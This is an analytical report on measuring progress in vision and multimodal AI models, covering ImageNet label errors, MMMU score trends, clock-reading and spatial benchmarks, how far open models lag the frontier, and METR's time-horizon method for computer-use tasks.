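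Such gains don't always carry over to other data. Two of the five changes, the new way of combining patches and a different way of encoding their positions, brought no significant gain when Mishra and colleagues tried them on a much larger dataset. They suspect the amount of data made the difference. More data didn't raise their zero-shot score either. Their mid-sized encoder was trained on at least 10 billion image-text pairs, mostly from Facebook and Instagram, and scored 83.07% on ImageNet. They measured 83.08% for the Perception Encoder of the same size, which was trained on 5.4 billion pairs.

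Mishra and colleagues did make an encoder more efficient to run. Partway through processing an image, their encoder discards patches that receive little attention, which frees compute for larger input images. With a small encoder, raising the image width from 224 to 288 pixels and keeping 70% of the patches at each of three layers increased accuracy from 72.2% to 72.8%. The encoder also processed 24% more images per second. These are single comparisons, so they don't show how much training or running efficiency improves each year.

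### Wrong labels and the score ceiling

Wrong labels are an obvious possible cause of the plateau, because they lower the highest score a model can reach. The group at the Czech Technical University in Prague that made the 2025 comparison has since relabelled all 50,000 images in the standard ImageNet test. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues describe the relabelled set, ReImageNet, in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026).

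The original labels give each image one class, usually the search term used to find it. For ReImageNet, seven trained annotators worked through groups of related classes. For each group, they studied the images, wrote a definition of each class and corrected misleading class names. They then drew a box around every object from the 1,000 classes that a viewer would notice at once, and gave it every label that applied. They limited the boxes to these objects because, when they tried to label everything visible, the results depended on how hard each person looked for tiny objects.

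To help the annotators, software proposed boxes and listed the 20 classes that OpenCLIP ranked as most likely. In a second round, still under way at publication, the annotators checked their work against suggestions from generative models. Such suggestions had proved useful in an earlier study by the group, *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). The annotators in that study adopted GPT-4o's answer, or added it to their own, for about half of the difficult images where the two differed.

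About 12% of the original labels were wrong. One photograph labelled "pier", for example, shows a suspension bridge and a cliff. A third of the images contain objects from several classes, and 3.8% contain no object from any of the 1,000 classes.

By these counts, the original label is valid for 43,964 of the 50,000 images, or 87.9%, which gives an estimate of the ceiling. A model that always named an object in the picture could score no higher, apart from chance matches on images with no valid class. It would probably score lower, because only one answer counts as correct in the original key even when a photograph shows several objects, such as a desk with a keyboard, a mouse and a telephone. CoCa's 86.3% and Perception Encoder's 85.4% are already close to that limit.

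EVA-02, which learned from ImageNet's training labels, scored 90.05% in the group's 2025 comparison. To get that far above 87.9%, it must have predicted at least a thousand labels that the annotators rejected, so it had evidently learned some of the dataset's labelling habits as well as the classes.

The gain from the new labels depends on the type of model. The scores below exclude images with no valid class, so they are higher than those in the main series and can't be added to it.

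| Model | Type | Original labels | New labels | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | generative | 72.5 | 77.6 | +5.1 |
| Qwen3-VL | generative | 71.0 | 77.0 | +6.1 |
| Gemma 4 | generative | 69.5 | 74.9 | +5.4 |
| SigLIP | contrastive | 84.9 | 87.9 | +3.0 |
| SigLIP 2 | contrastive | 85.8 | 88.4 | +2.6 |
| SigLIP 2, largest | contrastive | 86.7 | 89.0 | +2.3 |
| DINOv3 | ImageNet-supervised | 86.5 | 87.7 | +1.2 |
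| EfficientNetV2 | ImageNet-supervised | 87.1 | 88.2 | +1.2 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | ImageNet-supervised | 89.8 | 90.5 | +0.7 |
| EVA-02 | ImageNet-supervised | 91.3 | 91.4 | +0.1 |

Models that had learned less from ImageNet's labels gained more. Part of each gain comes from more lenient scoring, since any valid label now counts as correct. For a stricter test, Volkov and colleagues cropped 38,628 image regions, each containing a single labelled object. The largest SigLIP 2 scored 78.9% on these crops and EVA-02 scored 77.8%, although EVA-02 leads by more than two points on whole images.

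The new labels also have biases. The annotators weren't experts on animal species, and the suggestions they saw may have biased them towards answers that contrastive and generative models tend to give. Generative models' scores also depend on the test harness. In the study by Kisel and colleagues, LLaVA-OneVision scored 43.4% on the original labels when it had to answer with an exact name from a list of 1,000, and 62.0% when it could answer freely and the testers matched its answer to the nearest class name.

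Bad labels don't fully explain the slowdown, because correcting them reveals no hidden progress. The largest SigLIP 2 leads the original SigLIP by 1.9 points on the old labels and by only 1.1 on the new ones. In the 2025 comparison, Volkov and colleagues also tested models on the images that remained, about 73%, after they removed those with disputed labels. OpenCLIP, from 2023, scored 93.2% on these images, and SigLIP 2 scored 92.9%. Progress in recognizing ordinary photographs therefore seems to have slowed, and not only in test scores. Some room for improvement remains, because the largest SigLIP 2 still misclassifies 5.8% of the images that have one valid label on which the old and new annotations agree.

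### Other explanations for the plateau

Poor class names could also hold scores down. With ImageNet's original names and no sentence around them, SigLIP 2 scored 81.1% in the 2025 comparison. OpenAI's revised names raised this to 83.5%, and averaging over seven sentence templates raised it to 85.0%. Together, these changes to the text added 3.9 points, more than six times the 0.6-point difference between the best models of 2023 and 2025.

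But better wording would probably not reveal much hidden ability. Volkov and colleagues classified images without any text, by giving each one the most common label among its most similar training images. This beat the best text method by 1.5 points on the original labels but by only 0.1 on the cleaner subset, so most of the advantage apparently came from matching ImageNet's labelling conventions.

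A prompt's wording can also raise measured accuracy by accidentally fitting wrong labels. For the class "polecat", the template "a origami {class name}" gave 84% accuracy, while the next best template gave 52%. ImageNet contains no origami polecats, and only 32% of the images in that class are labeled correctly.

Developers also have less reason to pursue a higher ImageNet score than in 2021, because many now want an encoder for search or for a generative model. When Mishra and colleagues replaced one model's text encoder with a small language model, ImageNet accuracy fell from 79.2% to 77.1%, but caption-to-image retrieval on MS-COCO rose from 31.1% to 37.1%. Results also improved on their internal tests of matching videos with advertisements.

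### Encoders inside generative models

Zero-shot accuracy is an especially poor guide to an encoder's usefulness in a generative model. In *LeVLJEPA* (2026), Kuhn, Serra and colleagues tested this with three encoders that differed only in training method. All three had the same design and were trained on the same 92 million image-text pairs for the same number of examples. One used CLIP's loss and another used SigLIP's. The third, LeVLJEPA, learned to predict the caption's vector from the image's vector and vice versa, without ever comparing an image with wrong captions.

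The researchers then connected each encoder to two small language models. They kept the encoder and the language model fixed and trained only the connector, so any difference in the results had to come from the encoder's output. VQAv2 is a test of questions about photographs:

| Training method | Zero-shot ImageNet | VQAv2 with Llama-1B | VQAv2 with Qwen-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP's loss | 50.8 | 49.2 | 47.7 |
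| CLIP's loss | 47.3 | 51.6 | 49.4 |
| LeVLJEPA | 42.5 | 54.2 | 54.1 |
| No training | not tested | 43.2 | 43.6 |

The ranking on VQAv2 and two other question sets is the exact reverse of the zero-shot ranking, probably because the two uses draw on different parts of the encoder's output. Zero-shot classification compares a single vector for the whole image with the text, while the language model receives all 196 patch vectors. Contrastive training directly optimizes only the single vector, so the patch vectors improve as a side effect. Consistent with this, LeVLJEPA's patch vectors were also better for labeling which object occupies each part of an image.

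The experiment covers only three small encoders, and the researchers who ran it also developed the winning method. Some of the differences on POPE, the test for imagined objects, are no larger than the variation between training runs. The experiment shows that the two rankings can be opposite, but not that they usually are.

The larger study by Yang and colleagues better reflects the typical case. They kept each of the 70 encoders fixed, trained the connector and then the language model on the same data for every encoder, and averaged the results on 11 benchmarks. The largest SigLIP 2 and the largest Perception Encoder have almost the same zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, 85.0% and 85.4%. But with Qwen3 as the language model, SigLIP 2 averaged 54.6 and Perception Encoder 48.6. The original CLIP averaged 47.8, less than a point below Perception Encoder, despite a zero-shot score at least eight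 points lower. With SmolLM2 instead of Qwen3, SigLIP 2's lead over Perception Encoder shrank to less than a point.

Bolya and colleagues found that Perception Encoder's best features for language tasks are in the middle of the network. Yang and colleagues took their vectors from near the end, which may explain the model's weak result. Bolya and colleagues also trained a separate version to bring those features to the output. Yang and colleagues tested only a smaller model of this version, and it did no better with the two Qwen language models.

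Building a generative model for every encoder takes a lot of compute, so Yang and colleagues also developed RAVEL, a predictor that needs less. RAVEL starts with a set of images and their captions. For each image, it finds the 100 most similar images according to the encoder, comparing them patch by patch. It then finds the 100 captions that the language model represents most similarly to the image's own caption. The score is the average overlap between the two lists. This score had a rank correlation of 0.82 to 0.90 with the finished models' results, compared with less than 0.6 for the linear probe on ImageNet. So far the evidence comes only from the method's developers and from language models with fewer than 2 billion parameters.

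### Choosing a measure of progress

A good test of a contrastive model measures the output people will use and leaves room for a better model to score higher.

If the model will sort images into classes, the best test is a set of correctly labelled images from those classes, with the class names and sentence templates fixed in advance. ObjectNet is a reasonable public substitute. To estimate the label errors in ObjectNet and similar sets, Volkov and colleagues took images on which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2 gave the same answer, measured how often that answer contradicted the label, and subtracted the rate at which such shared answers were wrong on relabelled ImageNet. By this estimate, at least 2.3% of ObjectNet's labels are wrong, so its ceiling is at most 97.7%, and the best score in the comparison, 88.2%, leaves room for improvement. For ImageNet-Adversarial, the ceiling is at most 94.2%, and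 Perception Encoder already scores 92.6%.

For search, the tester should measure retrieval in the direction users need and on the kind of material they search. In tests by Mishra and colleagues, the mid-sized Perception Encoder beat their model in both directions on MS-COCO but lost in both on Facebook posts, the kind of data their model was trained on. For an encoder that will go into a generative model, the tester should build that model with the intended language model, or first narrow the choice with a method like RAVEL.

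The encoder's size and input resolution should stay the same throughout a series. Otherwise, the trend will mix gains from better training with gains from larger models or higher resolution. To check the test, the tester can score the newest model and one of the same size from two years earlier, then reword the class names or search queries and score both models again. If the rewording changes a model's score by more than the gap between the two models, the test is too imprecise to track progress.

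## Generative models: measuring gains on questions about images

Generative models improved much faster on their best-known test than contrastive models did on ImageNet. On MMMU, the set of university exam questions with figures, the best score rose from 57% in November 2023 to 88% in February 2026, about level with the best human result. Progress on other tests was less even. By around 2023, models could describe scenes about as well as people, but most still misread clocks in 2025.

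### The MMMU series

For *MMMU*, Yue, Ni and colleagues (2023) collected 11,550 questions in 30 subjects from exams, quizzes and textbooks. About 94% of the questions are multiple choice. The team compared models with people on the validation set, which has 900 questions, 30 per subject.

The human scores come from 90 final-year students, three per subject. Each student answered the 30 questions in their own subject, with textbooks but without the internet. The "worst" expert scored 76.2%, the middle one 82.6% and the best 88.6%. Since no student answered all 900 questions, the best expert must be a composite, presumably of the top student in each subject. Choosing the best of three students on 30 questions favours lucky results, so 88.6% probably overstates what one strong student per subject would score on new questions.

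The table tracks the leading models. The scores from Vals AI appear in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field. Vals AI says in *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* that it runs all its own evaluations. OpenAI's scores for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 come from AI Stats, a site that collects developers' results.

| Model | Date | Independent score | Developer's own score |
|---|---|---|---|
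| GPT-4V | November 2023 | 56.8% (Yue and colleagues) | |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | | 69.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 81.3% (Vals AI) | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 81.5% (Vals AI) | 84.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 83.2% (Vals AI) | 85.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 87.5% (Vals AI) | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 88.2% (Vals AI) | |

GPT-4V was already available when MMMU appeared, so its row uses the benchmark's date. The series has no entry between May 2024 and March 2025, although OpenAI released its first reasoning models in that period. The 12-point rise could have come at any time during that gap.

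OpenAI's scores are higher than Vals AI's by 2.7 points for GPT-5 and 2.2 points for GPT-5.1. The gain from GPT-5 to Gemini 3 Pro is 6.0 points when both scores come from Vals AI, but only 3.3 points with OpenAI's score for GPT-5. Models overtook the middle human expert in August 2025 according to OpenAI's scores, or in November according to Vals AI's.

The next table gives the rate of progress in three units. Only the two middle rows keep to a single tester.

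| Period | Tester | Points a year | Log-odds a year | Months for errors to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 to May 2024 | Yue and colleagues, then OpenAI | 25 | 1.06 | 12 |
| May 2024 to August 2025 | OpenAI | 12 | 0.70 | 15 |
| March 2025 to February 2026 | Vals AI | 7.5 | 0.59 | 17 |
| Whole series | mixed | 14 | 0.77 | 14 |

Measured in percentage points, progress slowed by 70% between the first period and the third. The slowdown is smaller when measured by the error rate, which took 12 months to halve in the first period and 17 in the third. In log-odds, the yearly gain fell by 0.47, with a standard error of about 0.25 if the four scores are treated as independent samples of 900 questions. That standard error does not account for the change of tester. The evidence for a real slowdown is therefore weak.

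Wrong answer keys probably had little effect on these rates. Yue and colleagues examined 150 of GPT-4V's errors and traced 2% of them to faulty annotation. Since GPT-4V got 43% of the questions wrong, this implies that roughly 1% of the keys are faulty and the score ceiling is near 99%. Using that ceiling raises the latest rate only from 0.59 to 0.63. The estimate is rough because it rests on three errors (2% of 150).

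The small differences at the top of the table could also be due to chance. If Vals AI used the validation questions, as Stanford HAI's comparison with the experts implies, a score of 88.2% has a standard error of 1.1 points. This evidence doesn't distinguish Gemini 3.1 Pro from Gemini 3 Pro or from the best human expert.

A higher MMMU score could reflect better perception, more knowledge or better reasoning. Yue and colleagues attributed 35% of GPT-4V's sampled errors to perception, 29% to missing knowledge and 26% to reasoning. GPT-4V therefore misread the image on about 15% of all questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gets 11.8% wrong for any reason. Perception has probably improved, unless newer models answer correctly without relying on the image. Some MMMU questions can be answered that way, and Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) removed such questions when they built MMMU-Pro, a harder version.

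The average also combines very different subjects. On the larger test set, GPT-4V scored 76.3% in the humanities and social sciences but 41.7% in technology and engineering. About 62% of its errors were in science and engineering. Later models can't have reached 88% without large gains in those subjects, where the images are often diagrams, graphs or chemical structures rather than photographs.

### Photographs, charts and video

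VQAv2, which tests models on questions about photographs, dates from 2017. Yue and colleagues cite a score of 85% for CogVLM, a generative model from 2023, so models took about six years to reach that level. The best models passed 85% on MMMU two years after its launch. People can reasonably give different answers to the same question about a photograph, so the highest achievable score on VQAv2 may not be far above 85%.

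The same CogVLM scored 32.1% on MMMU's validation set, where always choosing the most common option in each subject gives 26.8%. A buyer who judged CogVLM by VQAv2 alone would have expected far too much of it on technical figures. The six years on VQAv2 include several generations of specialised systems that came before today's generative models, so that period is a poor guide to how long a new photograph test would last.

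Current models still fall well short of full marks on specialist charts. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* lists scores on Chartography, another of the company's benchmarks, which tests models on graphs that professionals use, such as survival curves from medical studies, candlestick charts from finance and Bode plots from engineering. Gemini 4 Argon scores 71.6%, GPT-6 Astra 71.0% and Claude Opus 5.5 66.3%. GPT-6 Sol, another OpenAI model run at the same maximum setting as Astra, scores only 53.6%, so the test still separates current models clearly. All of these models are from 2026, so the scores are a useful starting point for tracking progress but don't yet give a rate of change.

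The record for video is longer but incomplete. Video-MMMU, launched in January 2025, has 300 educational videos of about eight minutes each. Its questions test whether a model can pick out details, grasp the concept and apply it to a new problem. People score 74.4%. In Stanford HAI's chart, the best model from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scores 65.8%, and the best from 2025, Keye-VL-1.5-8B, scores 66.0%.

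These results show almost no progress in a year, but that may only reflect which models developers submitted, since the chart has no entry for GPT-5 or any Gemini 3 model. MVBench, which tests the understanding of motion and sequence in video, has the same problem. Its best listed score is 74.1%, from JT-VL-Chat and JT3.5, and its top 15 includes none of the main frontier models of late 2025 or 2026. To determine when video models approach the ceiling on either test, an assessor would first have to run the current frontier models on it.

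Video-MMMU also measures how much a model learns from a video by comparing its answers to the same questions before and after watching. Human experts gain 33.1 points. GPT-4o gains 15.6 points, the most of any listed model, and about a third of the models do worse after watching. This gain is more informative than the overall score for someone who wants a model to follow a training video, because a model with enough prior knowledge can score well without using the video.

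### Describing scenes, 2017 to 2025

Few tests cover models from before 2021, and many of those models no longer run on current systems. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (Murlidaran and Eckstein, 2026) could include older models because work on it began in 2019. It compares descriptions by nine models with descriptions by people. Four of the models, released between 2017 and 2022, combine an object detector with a text generator. The other five are large generative models from 2023 to 2025, the latest being GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.

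The study used 200 pictures. Half were random photographs from MS-COCO, which mostly show simple scenes. The other half form the new Complex Social Behavior set, which ten research assistants selected from films because understanding the pictures requires some reasoning about what people are doing. One shows a nurse vaccinating a boy. The 2017 model's description included only a boy in a baseball hat and a man, while a 2024 model's description included the injection and the boy's reaction.

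Twenty people each wrote a description of every picture. Another 50 people voted for the descriptions that fitted best, and the winner became the reference. From the remaining 19, the researchers kept the four with the most votes and the four with the fewest, to show the range of human performance.

The score for a description is the cosine similarity between its vector and the reference's vector. The researchers checked this measure against human ratings of how similar two descriptions were. The measure agreed with individual raters better than the raters agreed with one another.

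| Models | MS-COCO photographs | Complex social scenes |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to 2022 | Level with the lowest-ranked human descriptions | Clearly below the lowest-ranked |
| 2023 to 2025 | Close to the top-ranked | Close to the top-ranked |

How large the gain looks depends on the pictures. On MS-COCO, the improvement over the decade looks modest, because even the early models could describe a surfer or a kitchen. On the film scenes, there is a much larger jump between the last early systems and the first large generative models.

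The generative models might have seen the film frames during training, so Murlidaran and Eckstein also tested the models on 100 new pictures that the researchers had not posted online. The generative models were again close to human level and OFA, the newest of the early systems, was again well below it, so memorised pictures don't explain the jump.

The researchers also sorted errors into five types. In a detection error, the model missed an object that matters to the scene. In a recognition error, it detected the object but misidentified it, for example by mistaking a doorway for a mirror. In a scene understanding error, it recognised the object but left it out of the description. In a hallucination, the model described an object that wasn't there, and in a spatial dependence error, it relied on different parts of the picture than people did.

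To find spatial dependence errors, the researchers covered a third of the picture at a time and collected new descriptions from models and people. If covering one area changes people's descriptions a lot but barely affects the model's, people and the model are relying on different areas.

The first four types of error, which did the most damage to descriptions, almost disappeared in the large generative models. Descriptions without any identified error had an average similarity of 0.71 to the reference, compared with 0.38 for those with a hallucination, about 0.41 for those with a detection or recognition error and 0.47 for those with a scene understanding error. Spatial dependence errors became less common on the film scenes but persisted, and descriptions with these errors had an average similarity of 0.56.

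These error counts are less reliable than the overall comparison. The researchers could inspect the object detector's output directly in the early systems, but they had to ask the newer models follow-up questions, and did so only where a description differed from the human ones. That change in method could explain part of the fall in errors. The spatial measure also uses only three covered areas per picture, so some of the disagreements could be due to chance.

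The similarity scores have limits too. The comparison with human ratings used descriptions from only three of the early systems, so it is unclear how well the measure separates two good descriptions. The newer models were also told to guess in one sentence what was happening and to leave out irrelevant objects, which pushes them towards the style of the human descriptions. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap on the film scenes, but it could explain small differences. Because all five generative models already match the best-ranked people, the current test can't show whether description improved between 2023 and 2025.

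### Skills that improved late

Clock reading is the best-known example of a simple visual skill that models lacked while passing university exams. Alek Safar's ClockBench has 720 questions about 180 clocks in 36 designs. When the test appeared in 2025, the best of 11 models scored 13.3% and people scored 89.1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*. By March 2026, GPT-5.4 had reached 50.6%.

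Those two model scores may not be strictly comparable, because the published human score has since changed to 90.7%, which suggests a revision to the test or its scoring. A safer series uses only results published beside the newer human score, from ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* and Stanford HAI:

| Model | Clock reading |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 11.1% |
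| GPT-5 Chat | 32.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B Thinking | 14.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B Instruct | 39.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 50.6% |

Clock reading started to improve late, but then improved quickly. The frontier gained 1.48 in log-odds from Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 to GPT-5.4 a year later, which is faster than MMMU improved in any period of its series. Much of the gain was a 36-point jump from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, which a straight line through the earlier scores would not have predicted.

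More reasoning didn't help at first. The versions of GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL that reason at length scored far below the versions that answer more directly, so a tester who always chose the highest reasoning setting in 2025 would have underestimated what the best models could do. General visual scores are also a poor guide to how well a model reads clocks. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, scored 83.9% on MMMU but 8.9% on ClockBench.

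When models misread a clock, their errors were also larger than people's, with a median of between one and three hours compared with three minutes. Stanford HAI describes an experiment in which Fu and colleagues trained models further on 5,000 synthetic clock images. The models improved on familiar designs but not on real photographs or clocks with unusual hands. Models that confused the hour hand with the minute hand also became worse at judging the hands' directions. This suggests that the errors come partly from difficulty combining several visual cues, which more pictures of the same kind won't necessarily fix.

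By November 2026, researchers were using general models to read clocks. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026) used GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, alongside a separate clock reader called ItsAboutTime, to read the time on generated pictures of clocks. That choice suggests that general models had become more dependable at reading ordinary clock faces. Most of the generated clocks have conventional styles, such as a brass or minimalist wall clock, so this evidence is not equivalent to a new ClockBench score.

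ZeroBench measures progress on 100 questions that its developers chose because the leading models of early 2025 could not answer them. One requires adding up the price of every item on a menu photographed from an awkward angle. None of the 20 models tested at launch answered any question correctly on the first attempt, but this result reflects how the developers chose the questions as much as how well the models could see.

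Two other measures, which give each model five attempts at every question, make a fairer starting point. The first counts a question as solved if any attempt is right, and the second only if all five are. On the first, the best model at launch scored 7%, according to ZeroBench's results page. A year later, *ZeroBench*, a paper at the ICML conference in 2026, reported a best score of 19%. On the second, the best score rose from 0% to 6%.

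A rise from 7 to 19% is a gain of 1.14 in log-odds in one year, with a standard error of roughly 0.5 because the test has only 100 questions. Progress on ZeroBench was therefore probably at least as fast as recent progress on MMMU, although the score remains low. The gap between 19% and 6% matters to anyone relying on such a model, because of the questions the model can solve, it solves most only some of the time. Most failures came from counting objects and recognising details rather than from the arithmetic that followed.

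Vision-language models are also weak at predicting how a scene will change. Researchers at Zhejiang University built SpaceCast-Bench, which asks 3,862 questions about 182 real indoor scenes. A model gets images of a room from one or more viewpoints and a description of a change, such as someone moving the bed 1.5 metres north. It then has to work out where one object would be relative to another, without a picture of the result. *VLM 在预测性空间推理上的缺口还有多大？*, a November 2026 article in the Chinese technology publication Leiphone, reported that the best of 21 models scored 58.0%, compared with 87.2% for people and 25.9% for random guessing.

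Six models trained specially for spatial tasks scored between 25.7 and 29.1%, at or barely above chance. General models did best, but not on every kind of change. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 45.3% on questions about moving, turning or removing one object and 69.4% on questions about rotating the whole scene. Asking models to write out their reasoning first did not consistently improve their scores.

When the researchers gave closed models the position, size and direction of each object as text, average accuracy rose by 30.7 points. These models could therefore work out much of the change once they knew the layout, and their main problem was getting a reliable layout from the pictures. A generated picture of the changed room helped less, because the image generator often got the change wrong. The models Leiphone names include GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen3.7-Plus, so GPT-6 or Gemini 4 may already do better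 than 58%.

### How long small and open models take to catch up

Many users run small models or open ones, whose weights they can download. A tester can measure how far these models lag behind the frontier by taking a past frontier score and finding the first small or open model that reached it. The lags in the examples below are rough because an earlier model may have reached the same score.

| Earlier frontier score | Open model that passed it | Approximate lag |
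|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 69.1% on MMMU (May 2024) | Qwen3-VL 4B, 70.8% (2025) | 1½ years |
| GPT-5, 84.2% on MMMU (August 2025) | Qwen 3.5 397B, 85% (February 2026) | 6 months |
| GPT-5.1, 83.2% on MMMU (November 2025) | Kimi K2.5, 84.3% (by February 2026) | 3 months |
| GPT-5, 150 on Epoch's index (August 2025) | Kimi K2.7 Code, 150.1 (June 2026) | 10 months |

Qwen3-VL 4B, in the first row, has only about 4 billion parameters, and LLM Stats' *MMMU (val)* lists it at $0.10 per million input tokens. A score that only the best closed model could reach in 2024 was therefore available at low cost a year and a half later. In February 2026, the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5 scored 82.3%, within two points of the score OpenAI had reported for GPT-5 six months earlier.

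The second and third rows cover large open models, which need far more computing power. Their lag on MMMU has been short, much shorter than at the benchmark's launch, when the best open models scored about 34% on the larger test set and GPT-4V scored 55.7%. Open models released in the first half of 2024 narrowed the gap, but VILA1.5 reached only 51.9% on the validation set, still below GPT-4V's score from November 2023.

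MMMU may understate the lag. The frontier barely moved between March and August 2025, so an error of a few tenths of a point in a follower's score could change its estimated lag by five months. The lag is longer on Epoch AI's general index, which suggests that open models are further behind on other skills. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.7 Code a range from 147.2 to 156.3 on that index. However, the index includes little testing of vision, and Kimi K2.7 Code, which was built mainly for coding, may not have been the strongest open model at the time.

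On Arena, where users choose between two anonymous text answers, the best closed model led the best open one by 174 rating points in May 2023, 7 in August 2024 and 49 in March 2026. Under the standard formula for such ratings, those leads correspond to the closed model winning about 73%, 51% and 57% of the votes. The gap nearly closed and then partly reopened, so a lag measured in one year may not hold in the next.

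Models with equal scores can also differ in how they reach their answers. On Video-MMMU, the small open model Keye-VL-1.5-8B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall score from the year before. But Claude gained 11.4 points from watching the videos, while Keye is listed with a gain of zero, though that zero may stand for a missing result. In the SpaceCast experiment, a written description of the room's layout raised the accuracy of general open models by only 10.9 points, about a third of the gain for closed ones. The open models apparently had more trouble using the layout even when they didn't have to infer it from pictures.

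On some skills, open models have led closed ones. Qwen3-VL 235B Instruct, an open model, read clocks better than any closed model in ClockBench's table until GPT-5.4 overtook it. A safety assessor who finds a worrying visual skill only in closed models should therefore test the best open models on it too. The assessor should also plan for an open model to match the closed ones within about six months, unless the test results support a longer lag.

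## Generative models at work: measuring gains on tasks done from screens and files

Generative models have improved faster at operating a computer than at answering exam questions about images. On OSWorld, the best-known test of computer use, the lowest error rate halved about every seven months between early 2025 and mid-2026, compared with every 17 months on MMMU. But a typical OSWorld task takes a person only about two minutes. On a newer version, where most tasks take more than an hour, the best models complete fewer than half. A useful measure of progress must therefore account for task length.

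### The time horizon, step by step

METR, a non-profit research group, measures AI progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR developed the measure for software tasks and describes the procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt each task with the same instructions and tools as the model. It times them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the influence of one very slow attempt. Nguyen and Fithian count about four human attempts per task in METR's set of 228. METR used an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks that had no valid measurement.

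METR then runs the model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta\,(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)$$

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task and h is the model's horizon. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a slope of 0.6, about the average for METR's tasks, each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by 1.8. A model with a horizon of one hour would then have these chances:

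| Human time for the task | 15 min | 30 min | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted success | 77% | 65% | 50% | 35% | 23% |

A user who needs 80% success could give this model only tasks of about 12 minutes, a fifth of its headline horizon.

To find the doubling time, METR plots the base-2 logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against its release date and fits a line. Each unit on this scale is one doubling, so a horizon that grows from one hour to four in 14 months has doubled twice, with a doubling time of seven months. METR found a seven-month doubling time for software tasks from 2019 to early 2025, possibly shortening to four months in 2024.

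The horizon describes only the difficulty of the task, not how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The human times also come from people who are new to the project, so an experienced employee would often need less time. A 50% success rate can combine tasks that a model always completes with tasks that it always fails. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

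### Horizons for computer use, driving and video

In July 2025, Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng applied the measure to nine existing benchmarks in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* They ran almost no new tests. For benchmarks with published results by task or difficulty level, they could estimate both the horizon and the slope. Many benchmarks have only one published overall score per model, which isn't enough to estimate both, so they assumed a slope of 0.6 and searched for the horizon at which the curve's average prediction, over all the tasks' human completion times, matched that score.

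In OSWorld, for example, Kwa and Cheng took human times from recorded demonstrations and divided them by 0.7236, because people completed only 72.36% of the tasks. This raises the median from about two minutes to 2.8. If every task took exactly that long, a model that scored 40% would have a horizon of 1.7 minutes. The actual calculation uses the full range of task lengths, and its result can be far off when the horizon is much longer or shorter than the benchmark's typical task.

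| Type of task | Horizon, early 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Computer use | about 2 minutes | similar |
| Driving (Tesla's software) | measured differently | about 20 months |
| Questions about videos | none that means anything | none |

Kwa and Cheng estimate that time horizons for computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning. The two minutes in the table come from dividing a software horizon of about 100 minutes by 50. At similar growth rates, computer use was about two years behind. Weak vision can't fully explain the gap, because it also appeared on WebArena, where models can read the text and structure of a web page directly.

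Driving improved much more slowly, by about 0.6 doublings a year. This estimate comes from a separate method based on real driving data, so it is only loosely comparable with the benchmark results.

Video questions have no usable horizon because accuracy falls slowly as videos get longer. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 81.7% on videos under 2 minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that line would put the 50% point beyond 1,000 minutes, far outside the data. Another benchmark, CG-Bench, marks the parts of each video needed for the answer. On 3,000 of its questions, doubling the length of those parts lowered GPT-4o mini's score by only 0.9 points, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. A question about a long video may need no more steps than one about a short video, so a plain percentage is a better measure for these tests.

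### What survives the criticism

Later analyses have cast more doubt on individual horizons than on their rate of growth. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data on 26 models, allowing a nonlinear relation between the time a task takes humans and its difficulty for models. They found that human time is a weak predictor of difficulty for software tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, which explains why models moved through that range so easily. A computer-use horizon that started at two minutes in 2025 would have to cross the whole range, but nobody has shown that human time is a similarly weak predictor for computer-use tasks.

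Two checks supported the exponential growth. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's ability with an item response model, without converting it into human time, and the rescaled abilities nearly matched METR's horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how uncertainty in the human times affects the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%.

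Estimates of long horizons are the least certain. In January 2026, METR increased its number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but it had measured human times for only five of them. In March, METR reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and earlier models' by less. By May, it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

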